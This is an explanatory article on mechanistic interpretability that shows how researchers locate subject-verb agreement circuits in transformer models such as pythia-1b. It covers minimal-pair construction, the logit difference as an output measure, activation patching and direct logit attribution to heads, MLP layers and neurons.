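# Locating circuits in transformers from differences in output probability

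## From a difference in probability to a question about mechanism

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Those probabilities reflect some of what the model has learned about grammar. A model that has learned English subject-verb agreement gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and a lower one after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompts differ by one letter, and three words separate the subject from the verb. The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both prompts, so matching the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" both times.

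The difference can be large. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using 192 pairs of prompts of this form and pythia-1b, an openly available model with about a billion parameters. In 94.8% of the pairs, the model gave the right verb the higher probability after both prompts. The log-probability of the right verb was on average 3.48 higher than that of the wrong one, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable.

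Figures like these show that the model gets agreement right in such sentences, but not how it does so. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) similarly note that models reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but that what form grammatical knowledge takes inside them is still an open question. For the two prompts about the cabinet, the narrower question is which parts of the network turn the number of the subject into the difference between the probabilities of "is" and "are".

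Such questions belong to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations of a trained network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Subject-verb agreement is a convenient case because the researcher knows the right answer and which word in the prompt determines it. But no rule that uses a fixed number of preceding words can always get it right, because any amount of text can come between a subject and its verb.

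### From the prompt to the verb

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The keys to the cabinet" is five tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, called its embedding, so "key" and "keys" have different embeddings. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream, which has 2,048 numbers per position in pythia-1b. In each of the model's layers (pythia-1b has sixteen), attention heads and an MLP layer compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. Researchers say these parts "read" from the stream when they multiply it by a matrix and "write" to it when they add a vector. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream, which does no processing itself, as a communication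 channel in which what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some later layer cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head working at position $i$ adds to the residual stream there the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

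where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to that position, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. The weights add up to one, and the head computes them by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at $i$ and all earlier positions. The weights settle where the information comes from, while the matrix settles what the head copies and in what form. A head working at "cabinet" could therefore put most of its weight on "keys" and bring over little more than the fact that the noun is plural. Pythia-1b has eight heads in each layer, 128 in all.

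An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 8,192 per layer in pythia-1b. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at that position and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, written $n_u$ for neuron $u$. The activation scales a fixed output vector $w_u$, and the layer adds $\sum_u n_u w_u$ to the stream. A common interpretation is that the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector is what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present. For example, a neuron with a high activation on plural nouns could add a vector that strengthens the plural signal for later layers.

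After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that $p(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. For two candidate words the total cancels, which gives

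$$\log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} = z_{\text{is}} - z_{\text{are}}.$$

A question about the ratio of two probabilities is thus a question about the difference between two logits. And because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, of contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers at that position. (Normalisation steps, which rescale the vector along the way, complicate this a little.)

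The architecture alone narrows the search. When the model runs on the two prompts, the runs start out identical except at the second position, where one has the embedding of "key" and the other that of "keys". By the end, they must differ at the fifth position, where both prompts have "cabinet". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole prompt, since attention cannot read from later positions. MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head must carry something from the subject towards "cabinet", either directly or through "to" and "the". Experiments are needed to determine which heads do this, what they carry, and what happens to the signal before and after.

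### Three jobs for any mechanism

Yao and colleagues divide the work of an agreement mechanism into three tasks: registering the subject's number, carrying it to the position before the verb, and favouring the matching verb form there.

The model may first represent a noun's number in its embedding. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM, an older type of network, to predict whether an upcoming verb would be singular or plural. They found that the main axis of variation among its noun embeddings separated singular from plural almost perfectly, although the network had seen neither number labels for the nouns nor the letters that spell them. Because "cabinet" has a number too, the model must also treat "keys" as the noun that determines the verb's number. It could do so through a mark that earlier layers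 write at the subject's position, through the weights of the attention head that carries the number forward, or through a combination of the two.

As explained above, attention heads must carry the subject's grammatical number to "cabinet". To favour the right verb, this information must then raise the logit of "are" relative to that of "is" when the subject is plural, and do the reverse when it is singular. A head's output may do this directly, or MLP neurons at the last position may first convert it into a form that the unembedding matrix maps onto verbs. This does not determine how many parts of the model share each step, or whether the same parts are used in other sentences.

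The two prompts form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the number of the subject and so call for different next words. The design comes from psycholinguistics, where, as *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) explains, experimenters hold most features of a sentence constant and vary only those that affect its grammaticality. Work on agreement has often used the term slightly differently, for two complete sentences with the same subject and different verbs, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A pair of prompts is more useful for locating a mechanism because it changes the input, and the researcher can follow that change through the network.

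A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure or replace separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A circuit is a set of components, often together with the connections between them, that is proposed to produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model's computation as a graph, with its steps as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for the behaviour. *Learning to Agree*, Hanna's poster on agreement in a small Pythia model, defines a circuit more strictly, as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the behaviour. The two definitions can give different circuits. For example, if a model has two routes from the subject to the verb and either would suffice, a minimal sufficient subgraph might contain only one of them, even though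 both are partly responsible for what the full model does.

### How the question developed

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues tested whether a network without built-in grammar could learn subject-verb agreement. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks that were then standard for language, and drew about 1.35 million training and test cases from Wikipedia. A network trained specifically to predict verb number was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, while a language model trained only to predict the next word chose the wrong verb form in 6.78%. The language model did worst on sentences with agreement attractors, which are nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". In the hardest of these cases it did worse than chance. A much larger language model still made errors 28.5% of the time with a single attractor. They concluded that next-word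 prediction was not a sufficient training signal for agreement.

That conclusion did not hold up for long. Two years after the first study, Gulordava and colleagues found high accuracy in LSTMs trained only to predict the next word, in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts. Researchers later tested transformers and examined how widely the behaviour holds. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. It scored 96% with the handful of verbs used in earlier tests, and 76% averaged over more than a thousand verbs. The behaviour to be explained therefore depends on which words researchers test, and an accuracy score doesn't show how the network produces that behaviour,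 however broad the test.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, added the question of which components pass a change in the prompt on to the output. They took their method from the study of causes in fields such as medicine. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, one can ask how much of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. In a language model, the changed word corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or an attention head to the aspirin. They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%; after "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. They then kept the original prompt, set one component to the value it takes under the altered prompt, and measured how much the probabilities changed. In one experiment with GPT-2 small,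 on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, intervening on the attention weights of ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. The method applies directly to the swap of "key" for "keys", which has the same form as the swap of "nurse" for "man".

A list of influential heads does not explain how they work together. Elhage and colleagues had explained this for toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues then gave the first detailed explanation for a natural task in a full language model. They described a circuit of 26 attention heads with which GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. Proposing a circuit also raises the question of how to show that it accounts for the behaviour and leaves out nothing important.

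Researchers now tend to take these questions in a particular order. They first build the contrast, which consists of a set of minimal pairs and a measure of the output. They then use attribution to split the logit difference into the amounts that individual components write directly to the output. Attribution misses any component that acts through others, such as a neuron at the position of "keys", so they next intervene by replacing a component's activation and recording how the verb prediction changes. Trying every replacement one by one takes a lot of computation in a model with more than a hundred heads and over a hundred thousand neurons, so researchers use faster estimates and automated search to find candidate circuits. Probing, in which a small classifier predicts the subject's number from the model's activations, helps establish what information is present at each point, but not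 whether the model uses it. Finally, they test the whole candidate circuit on the original sentences and on new ones.

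## Building the contrast and choosing the output measure

A single pair of prompts isn't enough to locate a mechanism. If the verb prediction changes when "key" becomes "keys", the change might depend on something specific to that noun or sentence. Researchers therefore generate hundreds of minimal pairs from a template. They also have to reduce the model's output to a single number, and different ways of doing this can identify different components.

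### Constructing the pairs

Yao and colleagues use the template "The [subject] [preposition] the [noun]", as in "The guard near the doctors". The subjects come from a list of sixteen nouns for people. The second noun is a distractor, which has its own grammatical number but does not control the verb. The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, as with "guard" and "guards".

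The two prompts should also line up token by token. If a noun were one token in the singular and two in the plural, every later word would sit at a different position in the two prompts. Copying an activation from position 5 of one run to position 5 of the other would then mix up two different words. Yao and colleagues kept only nouns that are single tokens in both forms. Their verbs ("is", "was" and "has" against "are", "were" and "have") are also single tokens, so each answer has one logit.

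Answers longer than one token need a workaround. For multi-token country names, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token, which works as long as the two answers begin with different tokens. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb conjugation in 29 languages and kept only verbs whose two forms differ just in the final token. Their prompts resemble a grammar exercise ("Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]"), and they acknowledge that this sacrifices naturalness for control.

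The prompt set must also be balanced. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit of "is" whatever the subject. If every prompt had a singular subject, this component would seem to help with agreement. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, it helps by 1 on the singular prompts and hurts by 1 on the plural ones, so its average contribution is zero. The distractors must also include both singular and plural nouns. If they were all singular, like "cabinet", every plural subject would come with a conflicting noun and no singular subject would, so researchers could not tell the effect of a plural subject from the effect of a conflict.

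Researchers who choose and test components on the same sentences will overrate components that matter there by chance. Yao and colleagues searched on 400 pairs and tested on others, but the two sets share the same sixteen subjects, so the split does not show whether the result depends on the vocabulary. To check this, they built further tests with thirteen new subjects and 36 new pairs of verb forms. They also took 80 prompts from Wikipedia articles and changed the number of the subject by hand, for example from "The origins of Imagism" to "The origin of Imagism". The contrast is harder to control in natural text. In one of these pairs, "affairs" becomes "affair", which changes the meaning as well as the number.

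Finally, the model should get both prompts of a pair right. Early in training, the models Yao and colleagues studied preferred the singular verb after every subject. Such a model has not learned agreement, and it gets half of the prompts right but almost no complete pairs.

Many researchers also drop the pairs on which the model fails, since these contain no successful computation to explain. Gidi and colleagues did this, and say that their results therefore describe successful conjugation and not the model's overall competence. The dropped pairs are unlikely to be a random sample. Yao and colleagues found that the fully trained pythia-1b failed on about ten of 192 pairs, and that these had a distractor of the opposite number. Filtering them out would remove some of the sentences in which the subject and the distractor compete most strongly, and would make the mechanism look more reliable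 than it is. A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the mechanism is absent. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes errors in closing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model. It is better to report how many pairs the filter removed and, if there are enough, to analyse them separately.

### The logit difference

Each experiment uses a clean prompt, whose answer the researcher is studying, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. A corrupted prompt can still be grammatical. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are both grammatical, and either can be the clean prompt.

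The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of the contrasting token. The softmax total cancels, as shown earlier, so this difference equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

Suppose that after "The key to the cabinet" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.03. The logit difference is $\log(0.30/0.03) = \log 10$, or about +2.30. The remaining 0.67, spread over words such as "was" and "in", does not affect it. If the probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" are 0.02 and 0.20, the logit difference is $\log(0.02/0.20)$, or about −2.30. Both calculations subtract the logit of "are" from the logit of "is", because "is" is the answer to the clean prompt. Under this convention, which *Beyond Patching* also follows, a working mechanism gives a positive value on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt.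 The gap of about 4.6 between the two values is the total effect of changing the subject's number, and patching experiments usually express a component's effect as a fraction of this total.

Using both prompts also helps separate agreement from a general preference for one verb. If the two logit differences were +3 and −1, their average of +1 would be the general preference for "is", and the subject's number would shift the logit difference by 2 in either direction from that average.

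In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue that the logit difference is also the natural unit for a transformer, because its logits are sums of its components' contributions. A component can add a fixed amount to a logit, but the resulting change in probability depends on what the other components add.

### Why paired probabilities bear on grammar

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because it reports something unusual. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky predicted that if word sequences were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. More recently, Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

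Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a comparison within pairs can work where a threshold fails. In their model, a speaker has a message $m$ and either expresses it grammatically ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string of words $s$ is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m).$$

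If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message, so that $\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$. An ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that is one error away from it requires the same message and also the error. If $\epsilon$ is the small probability of an error, then

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A,$$

where $A$ depends on how many different errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting the second expression from the first removes $\log P(m)$ and leaves only the cost of the error. For two unrelated sentences the messages differ, and the difference between their probabilities can easily outweigh that cost.

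The derivation rests on six assumptions. Messages and grammatical sentences correspond one to one, which Hu and colleagues ensure by counting choices of wording as part of the message. Speakers express most messages grammatically, and their chance of making an error varies little from one message to another. The other three assumptions concern neighbouring sentences: a sentence is not surrounded by grammatical sentences with far more probable messages, messages several errors away are not probable enough to make up for the extra errors, and the total probability of messages one error away is roughly proportional to that of the intended message.

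Sentences with similar messages can still differ in probability for reasons other than grammar. In an example from the same work, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Comparing "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges" would keep the subject and most of the message the same.

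The model leads to three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

- Across pairs, the log probabilities of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence should rise and fall together, and less so when the two differ more in meaning. Both held in the two languages.
- Within pairs, a larger difference in log probability should go with a larger difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This held in both languages. The link should also weaken as the meanings diverge, which it did in English, but there was no clear evidence of it in Chinese.
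- Without pairing, probability may separate the sentences poorly. They measured this by the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency, while the models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs.

The gap between 75% and 80% is not large, although none of the scores tried exceeded 0.75. We would also expect poor separation from a model that had learned little grammar. The third result therefore answers the objection about thresholds but provides little evidence of grammatical knowledge, for which the accuracy within pairs is better evidence.

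The logit difference fits this argument well. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" begin with the same five words, and the probability of those words cancels when one string's probability is divided by the other's:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{The keys to the cabinet are})}{P(\text{The keys to the cabinet is})} = \log \frac{p(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet})}{p(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet})}.$$

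Comparing two verbs after one prompt is already a paired comparison, because the subject and the distractor are the same for both verbs.

### Other measures and their errors

The choice of measure matters most in activation patching, where researchers replace an activation in one run with its value from another and record how the output changes. A good measure should identify the components that handle the subject's grammatical number and no others.

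The logit difference can falsely suggest that a replacement favors the right answer, because it also rises when the wrong answer becomes less probable. In the corrupted prompt above, "is" has a probability of 0.02 and "are" 0.20. Suppose a replacement damages the model and both fall to 0.01. The logit difference then goes from −2.30 to 0, halfway to its value on the clean prompt, although "is" has become less probable. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting the log probability of both answers alongside the logit difference, and it uses each prompt in a pair as the clean prompt in turn.

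The logit difference also misses any component that raises the logits of both answers equally, such as one that only detects that a verb should come next. This is an advantage when studying grammatical number, but it would be a serious omission in a study of how the model determines that a verb is due.

The log probability of the correct verb does change with such components, so using it in a study of number would credit them too. It also rises when a component suppresses unrelated words. Probability has the same weakness, and both measures saturate: they hardly change once the answer is nearly certain. With only two possible tokens, a logit difference of $d$ gives the correct one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The table shows the effect of a component that adds 1 to the logit difference from three starting points.

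| Logit difference | Probability of the correct token | Rise in its log probability |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 0.007 to 0.018 | 0.99 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.982 to 0.993 | 0.01 |

The component makes the same contribution in all three rows, but it looks about twenty times as important in the middle row as in the other two when measured by probability. Log probability reflects almost all of the contribution when the answer is improbable and hardly any of it when the answer is already likely.

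Because probability cannot fall below zero, measuring it can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed this on a name-completion task, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. Two heads in that circuit lower the logit of the right name. In one experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 after corruption, so patching a head could not lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. They missed one of the two heads because it lowered the probability by only 0.022. When they instead corrupted the prompt by replacing all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed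 both heads. With the logit difference, they detected both heads in each experiment.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution $P$ with the distribution $P_{\text{clean}}$ from the clean run:

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}.$$

Measuring the distance between full output distributions is useful when a task has no single pair of answers, but it counts a change in any word's probability. As *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out, a part of the model can therefore seem important because it moves the output away from both the clean and the corrupted distributions. A directional version corrects for this by subtracting the distance to the clean distribution from the distance to the corrupted one. In that paper, it gave much the same results as the logit difference.

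KL divergence can also miss a change in the contrasting verb. If the probability of "are" falls from 0.03 to 0.003 and the other words' probabilities rise proportionally, the logit difference rises by about 2.3, but the KL divergence is only about 0.04 because "are" had little probability to begin with. KL divergence can also become infinite when rounding turns very small probabilities into exact zeros, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports for Pythia-160M.

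Accuracy measures only whether the correct verb has a higher logit than the incorrect one. A replacement that moves the logit difference from −2.30 to −0.20 leaves accuracy unchanged, while one that moves it from −0.20 to +0.20 turns a wrong answer into a right one, even though the shift is only about a fifth as large. When many components each contribute a little, the whole change in accuracy can come from whichever one happens to move the difference past zero, so accuracy is better suited to checking a finished circuit than to finding its parts.

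In some studies no contrasting answer exists. Gidi and colleagues included languages such as Chinese, in which verbs have the same form with every subject, and for these they measured the logit of that form alone. A single logit has no fixed zero point, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also cannot be used to distinguish an effect on agreement from a general increase in the logits of many words. Among languages that do conjugate, Gidi and colleagues found that the important heads were more similar across languages when they measured the contrast than when they measured the single logit.

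### What the corrupted prompt traces

Activation patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which calls for "Mary". Changing the names in different ways traces different properties:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Expected answer | What the change traces |
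|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob … Alice | Bob | where the model represents the names themselves |
| John, Mary … Mary | John | which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary, John … Mary | John | which name is the answer, but not its position, which stays second |
| John, Mary … Alice | none | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | none | everything relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which names to replace can determine whether a well-established part of the circuit is detected. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", every measure missed at least two of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and left the last one unchanged, the logit difference revealed all three heads.

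In the agreement prompt "The keys to the cabinet", replacing "keys" with "key" traces the subject's number. Replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" traces the distractor's number and shows which components favor the wrong verb form. Changing both at once, to "The key to the cabinets", mixes the two effects, so a component that only reads the nearest noun would also respond. Replacing "keys" with "doors" changes the noun but not its number, so the logit difference should hardly move. This swap is a useful check on components that seem to respond to number. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes like these when looking for components, and a wider range of changes when testing a finished circuit.

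Some researchers have corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of replacing the words. This would be a poor choice for studying subject-verb agreement, because noise on "keys" destroys the noun's identity as well as its number, and leaves no second prompt with a definite answer to compare against.

Zhang and Nanda showed how much these decisions matter by repeating an experiment on factual recall. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had studied how GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", using noise to corrupt the prompts and probability as the output measure. They concluded that the model recalls such facts in MLP layers before and around the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They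 corrupted each prompt either by swapping in the other subject or by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored the clean MLP activations, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the output moved back towards the right answer.

Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token. The peak was much weaker with swapped subjects, whichever measure was used. Across different numbers of restored layers, it was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

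The measure changed which tokens seemed to matter. For each combination, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token, and divided the total by the corresponding total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The figures 4.33 and 1.22 are ratios of the effect at the last token to the effect at the middle tokens, so they do not mean that effects were larger in one measure than in the other. With swapped subjects, the effect at the last token is more than four times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, which fits the original conclusion well, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the logit difference shows a larger effect at the middle tokens than at the last one. Saturation may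 explain part of this, since probability exaggerates large effects that cross its steep middle range and shrinks small ones that stay near zero.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. In the name-completion task, the heads that copy the right name normally put 58% of their attention on it. Swapping the names shifts their attention to the other name just as strongly, while noise splits it, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. They acknowledge that this evidence is tentative, and noise does not always exaggerate the peaks. In arithmetic problems given to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction. They recommend measuring the logit difference and swapping tokens wherever possible, using noise only for prompts that have no suitable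 counterpart of the same length.

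## Direct logit attribution for heads, MLPs and neurons

Researchers usually start with direct logit attribution, which divides the logit difference among the components that write to the output and needs only one run of the model.

As explained earlier, the final residual stream $x$ at "cabinet" is a sum, here of the embedding $e$, the head outputs $h_i$ and the MLP outputs $m_l$. (Some models also add constant bias terms, which count as further items in the sum.) The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of $x$ with that vector. If we leave out normalisation for the moment and write $d = u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}$ for the difference between the vectors of the two verbs, then

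$$z_{\text{is}} - z_{\text{are}} = x \cdot d = e \cdot d + \sum_i h_i \cdot d + \sum_l m_l \cdot d.$$

Each term is one component's share of the logit difference. The share is large if the component's output is long and points roughly along $d$, and zero if the output is at right angles to $d$. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) applies this formula to pairs of verb forms in Gemma 2B to help find an attention head and a neuron that matter for subject-verb agreement.

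### Freezing the normalisation

Most models normalise the final residual stream before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each number. We can subtract the mean and multiply by $\gamma$ separately for each component's output, and $\beta$ only adds a constant. Dividing by $\sigma$ is harder to do separately, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components at once.

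The usual solution is to run the model, record $\sigma$, and treat it as a fixed number. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that this makes the normalisation linear without changing the result. The shares, each divided by the recorded $\sigma$, still add up exactly to the logit difference.

However, removing a component does not lower the logit difference by exactly that component's share. The removal usually makes $\sigma$ smaller, which amplifies everything that remains, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out. Suppose the logit difference is 2.30 and one head's share is 1.20. With $\sigma$ frozen, removing the head's output leaves 1.10. If $\sigma$ instead falls by 5%, the remainder is 1.10/0.95, or about 1.16, so removing the head lowers the logit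 difference by about 1.14.

The error can be much larger than in this example. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen score of each attention head in GPT-2 small with the effect of subtracting its output from the final residual stream and recomputing $\sigma$. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect. It was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without normalisation. However, they measured only the logit of the correct token. The discrepancy may be smaller for a logit difference, because any error that affects both verbs equally cancels.

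The ranking of components may also be more reliable than their exact scores. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how the model completes ranges of years, compared projection scores for neurons with direct effects measured by intervention. The two methods gave similar results, which differed mainly in magnitude.

Freezing $\sigma$ also hides components that work by changing it. Some neurons in the last MLP layer, called confidence neurons, have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they contribute almost nothing directly to any logit difference. But when they increase $\sigma$, they shrink every logit difference and make the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version without normalisation.

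### A worked example

Suppose the logit differences in the earlier example, +2.30 after "The key to the cabinet" and −2.30 after "The keys to the cabinet", come from a very small model. The table splits both values by component, with positive numbers favouring "is". The last column is half the difference between the values for the two prompts.

| Component | After "The key…" | After "The keys…" | Half the difference |
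|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "cabinet" | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Head A | +1.20 | −1.20 | +1.20 |
| Head B | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| MLP C | +1.40 | −1.60 | +1.50 |
| Total | +2.30 | −2.30 | +2.30 |

MLP C and head A contribute most on the singular prompt. The embedding of "cabinet" favours "is" by 0.10 in both prompts (assuming that $\sigma$ is the same in both), so this contribution cannot depend on the subject. The last column removes such constant contributions. It also shows that the subject's number shifts MLP C's output by 1.50 in either direction, slightly more than its score on the singular prompt.

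A negative contribution means that the component raises the contrasting token's logit relative to the target's. After "key", head B makes "are" more probable relative to "is". Projecting its output on each verb's vector separately shows whether it raises the logit of "are" or lowers that of "is". Head B's contribution also changes sign with the subject's number, so the head consistently makes the verb that disagrees with the subject relatively more probable. A head that copied the distractor's number would also have a negative score after "The key to the cabinets", but its score would stay the same if "key" became "keys".

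Components that lower the right answer's logit are not necessarily faulty. Wang and colleagues speculate that the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. A component can also score negatively because it removes something that an earlier one wrote. If head B cancelled a third of head A's output, reporting their combined contribution of 0.80 would be more informative than interpreting +1.20 and −0.40 separately.

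### Splitting an MLP layer into neurons

An MLP layer's share splits further, into one term for each neuron. With $\sigma$ frozen, a neuron with activation $n_u$ and output vector $w_u$ contributes

$$\frac{n_u \,(w_u \cdot d)}{\sigma}.$$

The dot product $w_u \cdot d$ depends only on the model's weights and shows which verb the neuron favours when its activation is positive. The activation determines how strongly it does so on a given prompt. MLP C's +1.40 might consist of the following, where the output weight is $w_u \cdot d / \sigma$:

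| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| All others | | | +0.20 |

A neuron contributes nothing if its activation is zero or its output vector is orthogonal to $d$, so a large output weight or a high activation alone doesn't guarantee a contribution.

In Pythia, activations can be large and positive but only slightly negative, so a neuron can strongly favour only one of the two verbs. A neuron that detects plural subjects might favour "are" after "keys" and be almost inactive after "key". Gemma's MLP layers compute each activation by multiplying two values, so it can be large and positive or large and negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà note that a single neuron can then favour plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

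### Reading attention patterns beside the scores

A head's share shows how much it favours one verb, but not which words it draws on. For this, researchers look at its attention pattern, meaning its weights $a_{ij}$. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) combines the two kinds of evidence by splitting a head's score by source token. In the notation used earlier, the amount that comes from position $j$ is

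$$\frac{a_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot d}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose head A gives "key" a weight of 0.6, and the vector it copies from that token would contribute 1.80 at full weight. Then "key" accounts for 1.08 of the head's total contribution of 1.20. If "cabinet" has a weight of 0.3 and would contribute 0.30 at full weight, it accounts for 0.09. The remaining 0.03 comes from the other three tokens.

The attention weights alone would not establish this, because they do not determine what the head copies. A head could put 90% of its attention on the subject and copy only the information that the noun refers to a physical object, so its output would be the same for "key" and "keys". Heads also often attend strongly to the first token of a text. In one GPT-2 model that Baroni and colleagues examined, 55% of the heads put at least 30% of their attention on it.

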